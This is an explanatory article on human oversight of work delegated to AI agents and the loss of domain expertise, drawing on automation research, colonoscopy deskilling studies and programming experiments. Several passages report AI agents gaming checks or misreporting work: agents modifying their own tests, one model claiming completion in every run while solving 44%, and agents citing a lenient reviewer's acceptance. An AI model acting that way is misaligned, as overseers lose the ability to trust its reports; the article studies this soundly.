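# Human Oversight of Work Delegated to AI and the Loss of Domain Expertise

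## What does it mean to supervise work that an AI does?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does, checks the result, and corrects or stops the system when necessary. Lawmakers and companies rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. To do this well, a person needs domain expertise, which is knowledge and practised skill in the field of the work rather than in using AI. People acquire that expertise mostly by doing the work, so handing the work to a machine removes the practice that made them able to check it. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago in cockpits and chemical plants. It has now reached office work through AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

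*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility that also settles who is accountable for the outcome. When work is delegated to an AI agent, the agent gains the power to act, but a human supervisor still answers for the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines supervision, which most of the literature calls "oversight", as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Verification is the narrower task of establishing whether a piece of work is correct and fit for its purpose, so a supervisor who approves work on trust has supervised it without verifying it.

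How much work people now delegate to AI varies widely between firms. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. It is self-reported, the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and Anthropic sells the coding tool in question. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, according to Anthropic's study of its own staff, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Most firms delegate far less. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia,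 only about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents.

### Four jobs, and one billing program

Suppose a company charges its subscribers by the month, and the manager of its billing system wants those who cancel mid-month to pay only for the days they used. She gives the job to an AI agent that can edit the program, run its tests and release the new version.

The manager's first job is to specify the task. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, call this steering and divide it into configuration (which files the agent may touch, what needs approval) and guidance (context, a revised plan, a worked part of the solution). However careful she is, her instructions will have gaps. Passi and Singh write that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, since the agent decides how to reach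 the goal. Here the manager does not say how long a month is, and the agent divides the monthly price by 30.

Monitoring comes next, while the agent runs. The agent opens files, passes tests and changes its plan, and one line somewhere in its output contains a 30. Nobody reads all of this output, but an expert can pick a signal that would look wrong if the work had gone wrong. A researcher in the biology laboratory did this with an analysis of walking fruit flies. He plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should alternate. If they did not, he knew that something earlier in the analysis had failed. The billing manager could watch what the program charges a customer who stays for a whole month, which should equal the full price.

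Then she reviews the finished work. The agent reports success, and all the tests pass because whoever wrote them happened to use dates in April and June, which both have 30 days. In a month of 31 days, a customer on a 62-dollar plan who leaves after ten days should pay 20 dollars, but the program charges 20.67. Passi and Singh describe a similar real case, in which scientists asked an agent to compare the speed of a group of flies with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and the benchmark counted it as correct, and only checking the procedure revealed the error.

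The remaining job is to intervene by halting the release, correcting the code, or undoing the damage. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A stop button provides only the control. Timing also matters, because tasks differ in what Tomašev and colleagues call reversibility. The manager can discard a draft of the program without harm, but after the invoices go out she has to arrange refunds and apologies.

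### Why a long task is harder to check than a prediction

Much of the older thinking about checking AI assumed a single output. For example, a tool might examine a head scan, mark a suspicious region and give a probability of bleeding. The radiologist can look at the same scan and only has to decide whether it shows bleeding.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how AI work became harder to supervise. Systems that generate text or code already produce results with no single right answer to compare against. Agents also take a long series of intermediate actions, faster than a person can review them, and these can alter files or send data before anyone has looked. The supervisor has to judge these actions as well as the final result. She is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so she approves steps while pursuing her own goal.

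The amount of reading alone can defeat her. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a trivia question about which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Early mistakes also carry forward. If each of 100 steps had an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 37% of the time. (Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

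Some long tasks are easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues note that software can check a formal mathematical proof, however long it took to write, whereas open-ended research takes a lot of human attention to check. Ordinary programming is somewhere in between, and checking has become the slow step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms brought in agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

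### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervision of this kind tends to undermine itself. She wrote about operators in process plants, with examples from aircraft. She argued that designers think of human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

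Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced. A takeover also requires more skill than normal running, because it usually happens when something has gone wrong.

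The same is true of knowledge of the plant. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and in her account this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that experience.

An operator who must suddenly take over an automated process has to act with little knowledge of its current state, even if she has kept all her skills. People who control a process by hand keep a current picture of it in their heads, made up of predictions and decisions that will be useful later. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it.

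The operator of an automated system still has to monitor it. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A worse problem is that the operator cannot recheck the computer's decisions as they happen and can only ask whether they seem acceptable. The company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operator, weighing more factors at greater speed. Bainbridge calls checking decisions this way "an impossible task", because if human judgment was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear what the operator should judge it by.

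Two consequences follow. Plants that former manual operators supervise are living off skills that the next generation will not have. And the most successful automated systems, the ones that hardly ever need a human hand, may need the largest investment in training, because normal work no longer provides any. (Where alarms are frequent, she concedes, operators get plenty of practice.)

Bainbridge's argument is five pages long and rests on scattered studies and observation, with no experiment of her own. Whether people measurably lose skill when AI does their work is a separate empirical question. Mitchell and colleagues apply nearly all of her argument to AI agents, but parts of it transfer poorly. The billing manager doesn't need precise hand-eye timing, and she can usually hold a release until tomorrow, while an operator with a runaway reactor can't wait. Bainbridge also notes that people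 can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Her account of knowledge transfers much better. Someone who has corrected a few hundred wrong invoices will think to ask about February, and it is hard to see why someone who has only approved other people's changes would.

### Lost skill, lost awareness and undue deference

When the manager lets the 30 through, the cause could be any of three quite different failures, which discussions of oversight often run together.

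She may have lost the skill. *Deskilling* is the decline of a skill that a person once had, through lack of practice. The manager wrote billing code for years and would once have stopped at that line, but after two years of approving changes she reads past it. A new colleague who never wrote billing code would miss the line as well, yet he has lost nothing, and he needs teaching where she needs practice. (Bainbridge applies the word to jobs: employers deskill a job when they reduce it to monitoring.)

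A supervisor may still have her skills but not have followed the work. She is then slow or unable to step in because she does not know what the system has been doing, which is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. For example, she comes back from a meeting to 40 changed files and a request for approval, and would need an hour to work out where things stand. Psychologists say that she lacks situation awareness, the perception and understanding of what is going on around her.

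*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. In this version, the manager knows billing, has followed the work and wondered about the 30. But the agent says in its summary that the calculation was verified, so she doesn't look into it.

One way to tell these three failures apart is to ask what would have helped the supervisor catch the error. An hour spent reading the history of the changes restores lost awareness but not lost skill. If she finds the error once the agent's summary is hidden, she had been deferring to the agent. The failures also reinforce each other, since a supervisor who doubts her own skill has a better reason to defer. An experiment that only counts missed errors measures the combined effect of all three.

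### Keeping the right to decide and losing the decision

Whichever failure occurs, the manager can still approve the work, but she no longer has real authority over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who is informed.

In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior becomes informed with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that rises with her effort, and the subordinate becomes informed with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and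 1, measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

In the middle term she is uninformed and approves whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority even though she keeps formal authority. Aghion and Tirole call such approval rubber-stamping. It is the rational choice in the model because some of the projects would do her serious harm, she cannot tell which, and his proposal is worth something to her on average.

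As an invented example, let *B* be 100 and *e* be 0.95, and let the supervisor's chance of being informed drop from 60% to 10%. With *α* at 0.9, her expected payoff before the cost of learning falls from about 94 to 87. With *α* at 0.5, it falls from 79 to about 53. So a supervisor whose agent mostly proposes what she would have wanted can give up nearly all her control and hardly notice the effect on results until the proposals get worse.

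In the model, *E* falls when it becomes harder to learn about a proposal, and the paper's example is a superior with too much to oversee. Deskilling and the out-of-the-loop problem plausibly lower *E* in the same way, since both make the agent's proposals harder to understand. The model does not capture automation bias, because an informed superior in it always acts on what she knows.

Aghion and Tirole's model needs some care when the subordinate is a machine, because they had in mind employees who care about their own careers and comfort. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which AI models behaved as if they had one. Even without a hidden agenda, a badly specified goal can lower *α* below 1. In the model, the supervisor's ignorance also has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less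 often shows more initiative. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of software.

An uninformed superior does not always have to give way completely. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior is able to check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful options. The billing manager could demand proof that a full month always costs the full price, whatever its length. But she would need to know enough about billing to ask for that proof and enough about programs to recognise it.

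A 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, suggests that many teams have formal authority over their code but little real authority. Of 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe, 82% said people at their firms still check most or all AI-written code by hand, Inc. Russia reports. Yet 58% said they understand only the code's general intent, and 26% were confident they understand it as well as human-written code. The survey asked respondents to describe their own understanding and did not test it.

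## Do people lose skill when AI does the work?

Very few researchers have measured whether people get worse at a job after AI takes over part of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, of colonoscopy in Poland, with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill. There is better evidence for a different problem, that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. A recent name for this is "never-skilling", which The Next Web used as a title.

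To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start working with AI, which can take months or years. They can detect a failure to learn by comparing learners who had AI with learners who didn't, which may take only an afternoon. This is probably one reason the evidence on learning is stronger.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. As the doctor works, AI tools mark anything in the camera's picture that looks like a growth.

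*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres had joined a randomised trial, so the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The main analysis compares examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of 27.6 years' experience.

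Before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, with the tool off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop could still have a cause other than AI. The trial randomised days, but only after the installation, so the before-and-after comparison is between one autumn and the following winter.

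The patients changed between the two periods. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men have more. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. However, they could not adjust for everything, and the centres had no record of why 37% of patients were examined.

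The workload changed much more. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors might have found less simply because they were busier and more tired. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to settle this.

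When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be chance. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about eight percentage points. If this tool worked as well, something had lowered detection throughout the second period, whether the AI was on or off. A loss of skill could have done that, but so could different patients or a heavier workload. Budzyń and colleagues suspect from the same figures that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials had already got worse through using it on other days.

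The fall also varied widely between centres and doctors. At the centre with the highest starting detection rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12 percentage points. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations without AI but account for roughly two thirds of the missing detections. Groups that start unusually high tend to drop back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the better centres. Advanced adenomas matter most to patients, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

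### Less skill or less effort?

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it within three months, and thought a change in habits was more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but their own explanation is closer to Osmani's. They suppose that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the picture less when an AI tool was marking it. Doctors who have learned to wait for the tool's marks might keep waiting for them when they work without it.

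In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for controlled trials.

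The remedy depends on why a doctor's adenoma detection rate has fallen. A doctor who has stopped concentrating may need only a reminder that the tool is off, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale growth needs practice.

### The Norwegian and Japanese results

The closest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

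The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed, which doesn't suggest a decline. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, the rate after AI was no better than the rate before it. The tool therefore helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but did not harm their unaided skill or lastingly improve it.

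The Norwegian study weakens the case for deskilling but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, 0.69, lies outside that interval. But the Norwegian study ignored polyps under five millimetres, so a decline in spotting the smallest ones would not show up in its results. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

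Pedersen and colleagues also point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline might therefore be real but temporary, and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. It would not reassure someone who supervises AI agents, though, because she uses them every day, which makes her situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

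A Japanese study makes even this explanation doubtful. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors over three years of continued AI use, and the doctors' detection without AI kept improving, especially among those who were already good, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors learn a lot in three years anyway, which could hide a loss. Of the three studies, one found a sizeable fall, which has several possible causes, and the other two found no fall.

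### Pilots and accountants

People have worked with older kinds of automation for much longer, and some of them show clearer signs of declining skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the research on airline pilots. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014), pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A wider review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) likewise found that unused skills fade faster when a task depends on thinking or accuracy than when it is physical. This is a concern for people who supervise AI, because almost all of their work is thinking.

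Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), often cited alongside Casner's study, tested only manual control. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision landing approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school did. Manual skill therefore seems to need regular practice too, even for pilots with long careers. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require recent practice. The study is observational, so pilots who had flown more in recent months may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Gan and Gan conclude that none of this research isolates how a change in practice affects a person's later ability.

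The closest parallel to the billing manager is a group of accountants. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team examined a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. When the system was no longer there, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. Fatigue or a few unusual patients cannot explain that loss, and the skill was ordinary professional knowledge of the sort that AI agents now replace. However, the study is a single case with no comparison group, and it provides little evidence of how quickly skills are lost. An employer would like to know whether that takes one year or eight, but the studies here cover three months in Poland and a decade among the accountants.

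### Learning a programming library with AI

The best experiment on failure to learn is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. The first had to print a line every second while other parts of the program ran, and the second had to fetch records and handle a missing one. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI chat assistant, which could write the full solution to both tasks on request. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

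The group with AI scored about 50% on average, and the group without it about 67%. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as both 4.15 points out of 27 and 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%.) Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant, so the AI group was only slightly faster on average, and the difference could be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

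Shen and Tamkin think that the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors were typing slips, but others arose because the programmer had misunderstood how Trio works, and nobody could fix those without understanding it better. The two groups differed most on the debugging questions, which asked them to find and diagnose errors in code. This comparison by question type was not in the researchers' preregistered plan, so it deserves less confidence than the overall gap.

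In the experiment, the group without AI did better at every level of experience, so the result was not limited to beginners. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although a summary of the experiment by Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior". Even an experienced supervisor has to keep learning, because the tools and rules of her field change. If an agent handles everything new, she may keep her old knowledge and still become unable to judge the work.

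### Uses of AI that preserved learning

Results varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of these participants' screens and sorted the participants into six patterns of AI use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
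| Relied on it to find errors or confirm that their code was right | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and they took no longer. People who used the assistant to check their work scored lowest. They wrote more of the code themselves than those who pasted everything in, but learned less and took the most time. Each group had four people, so this result may be due to chance. If it isn't, delegating the checking reduces understanding more than delegating the writing does.

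The table does not show that using AI differently would have produced better learning. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able from the start. The top score also comes from only two people. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand, a popular remedy, scored no better than those who pasted it. This small result suggests that extra time with the code did not help by itself.

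To find out whether the kind of help makes the difference, researchers have to assign it. Bastani and colleagues did this in a high-school mathematics experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), giving some pupils an AI tutor that provided answers and others one that gave hints instead. Both tutors helped during practice. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the answer-giving tutor did worse than classmates who had no AI tutor, but the hints largely prevented this harm. Schoolchildren practising set problems are very different from professionals at work, but the result makes it more likely that the differences in Shen and Tamkin's table come partly from how people used AI and not only from who they were.

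Other experiments have found a milder effect, in which people produced better work with AI but became neither better nor worse at doing it themselves. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing of posts and performance reviews, but the improvement was gone when they next wrote alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave consultants without technical training an AI for data science and compared it to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they no longer had the AI. A manager who judged these people's competence by their output with AI would have overestimated it.

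Shen and Tamkin's experiment may overstate or understate the loss of skill in real jobs. It lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the gap would grow or close over months of work. The participants received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, and had no further use for Trio. People who need a tool for their job may try harder to understand it. On the other hand, the participants had a chat assistant that only responded to questions. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which require even less input from users, but they did not test this.

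Experiments of this kind are also becoming harder to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a group that didn't use AI.

### Worry and self-report

Much of what people cite as evidence of deskilling shows only that workers fear it. Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a survey by Microsoft Research and a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student in which office workers said generative AI made their tasks feel easier. The researchers concluded that these workers were leaving the problem-solving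 to the AI and concentrating on gathering and combining its answers.

Anthropic has surveyed and interviewed its own engineers. It calls their predicament the "paradox of supervision", which is Bainbridge's argument applied to coding with AI. The engineers' accounts are useful because they know the work well, but self-reports can be wrong in either direction. An engineer may not notice that a skill is fading until she needs it, or may feel out of practice but still do well when tested.

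Self-reports can still be informative. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the participants without AI correctly believed that they had learned more. Some of those with AI wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they had only just finished the task and taken a quiz on it. An engineer would find it much harder to compare her present ability with what it was two years ago.

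Mitchell and colleagues draw on all these kinds of evidence to claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." The claim is a reasonable warning, but existing measurements do not yet establish it as fact for people who supervise AI agents.

### Doing the work and checking it

For a supervisor, what matters is whether she can still verify the work. Most researchers have tested whether people can do it.

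| Evidence | Decline, failure to learn, or worry | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (Polish doctors) | Possible decline, cause unclear | Doing: finding adenomas without AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues (Norwegian doctors) | No decline found after AI was gone | Doing: finding larger polyps without AI |
| Casner and colleagues (pilots) | Probable decline, mainly in thinking skills | Doing: flying by hand |
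| Rinta-Kahila and his team (accountants) | Decline, in a single case | Doing: routine accounting tasks |
| Shen and Tamkin (programmers) | Failure to learn | Mostly checking: debugging, reading code, concepts |
| Bastani and colleagues (pupils) | Failure to learn | Doing: solving mathematics problems |
| Surveys of health-care workers and engineers | Worry | Neither |

How much losing a skill weakens oversight depends on the job. An endoscopist checks an AI tool largely by looking for growths it has missed, which is the same search she would make without it. If she gets worse at finding growths unaided, she also gets worse at checking the tool. But the billing manager might forget how to write the program and still see at once that a customer's bill is too high. She might also write good code but be careless when reading someone else's.

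Shen and Tamkin came closest to measuring the ability to check AI's work. They left code-writing out of their quiz because syntax errors are easy to correct with AI or a web search, and included debugging and code-reading questions because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code. But their participants answered questions about short pieces of code just after a lesson, and did not have to find a mistake in a long piece of work that an agent had presented as finished.

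None of the researchers in the table tested how well the same professionals detected errors in AI work before and after months of delegating work to AI. Gan and Gan propose a similar study that would combine records of the work people still do themselves with repeated tests of which errors they can detect.

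## What does it take to catch an error in AI work?

A supervisor who has forgotten how to do a job can still oversee it well if the results are easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes patience, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 times 97 is correct without knowing how the AI got there. Other results are as hard to check as to produce. If an agent reads 300 contracts and reports that none contains a penalty clause, the supervisor can't tell from the report whether it missed one, and can only be sure by reading the contracts herself. Most delegated work is somewhere in between. To catch errors in it, she needs the expertise to recognise them, but she also needs to know what has been happening and to pay attention at the right moment.

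### What a machine can check

Software can check a formal proof by confirming that each line follows from the ones before. A person still has to read the statement being proved, but not the steps in between. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a program sorts lists of numbers, and she writes the requirement as "the numbers in the output are in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The engineer forgot to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

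Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so passing it doesn't prove that the program works on other inputs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designers wanted. That seems right, but the guarantee is very hard to give.

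The billing program from earlier shows why. Suppose the manager asks the agent to refund the unused part of a prepaid month when a customer cancels. A customer on a 60-dollar plan who leaves after 10 days of a 30-day month should get 40 dollars back. The agent writes the code and a test that sends one cancellation and expects a 40-dollar refund. The test passes. Later, a customer cancels, but her phone loses its signal before the confirmation arrives. The app sends the request again, and the program refunds another 40 dollars.

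Nobody told the agent that a repeated request must not produce a second refund. People who have worked on payments take this for granted, so they might leave it out of their instructions. Once someone thinks of it, a test that sends the same cancellation twice and expects one refund takes only a few lines. A machine can do the checking, but only after a person with domain expertise has supplied the requirement. Tests that the agent writes for itself are a weak safeguard, because it can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both the code and the tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that agents may also modify their own tests.

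*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on a set of 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four AI models. One model handed in work in all of its runs, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

Scientific work has unstated requirements too. In the fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, one task was to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The data passed between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If an agent doesn't allow for this, every label is one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks normal. The left and right legs still alternate, so the quick check that the researcher used to catch other mistakes would not reveal this one. To catch it, someone has to know that the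 two languages count differently and think to compare a label with its frame.

### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Open-ended research has no test suite, and often the only way to judge it is to ask an expert. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They were unusually well qualified to do this because they had spent months on the same questions.

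The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The experts gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

One of the questions was how to detect that the data a model receives differ from the data it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". In the other paper, the agent had tested its ideas on a handful of personality traits that looked hand-picked. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every number.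 A reader could rerun all of it successfully and still miss the main fault, because to see it she must know what evidence would settle the question. (A script could have caught a smaller fault. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and the limit was nine.)

AI reviewers caught errors better than one might expect. The agents had to send their drafts to several of them, and they raised many of the experts' objections, including the one about generalising from a few failed signals. But the reviews mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When one lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports. The experts' main contribution was therefore to identify which faults mattered most. The results also don't show how well the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because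 both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already chosen their own approach to the same question, which may have made them harsher. But ordinary expert review is not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. General knowledge of a field may not be enough to check research in it. The best checker is probably someone who has worked on the same question, but a firm that still employs someone to do the work saves little by delegating it.

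### Taking over from a machine

Even an expert needs to know the state of the work before she can correct it. The classic experiment on this is Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The system's role ranged from none, where participants decided everything themselves, to full control, where they only watched. In between, participants chose with the system's advice, or approved or vetoed its choices. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

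People who had only watched took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They took in the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. The effects were smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it.

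The experiment used a short laboratory task, and the supervisor of an AI agent can usually take more time over a decision. But the finding about understanding is a warning for anyone who relies on an agent's log, because a supervisor may read a complete log of what the agent did and still not grasp why the program works the way it does.

A more recent experiment suggests that this happens with code. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the program. They lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent.

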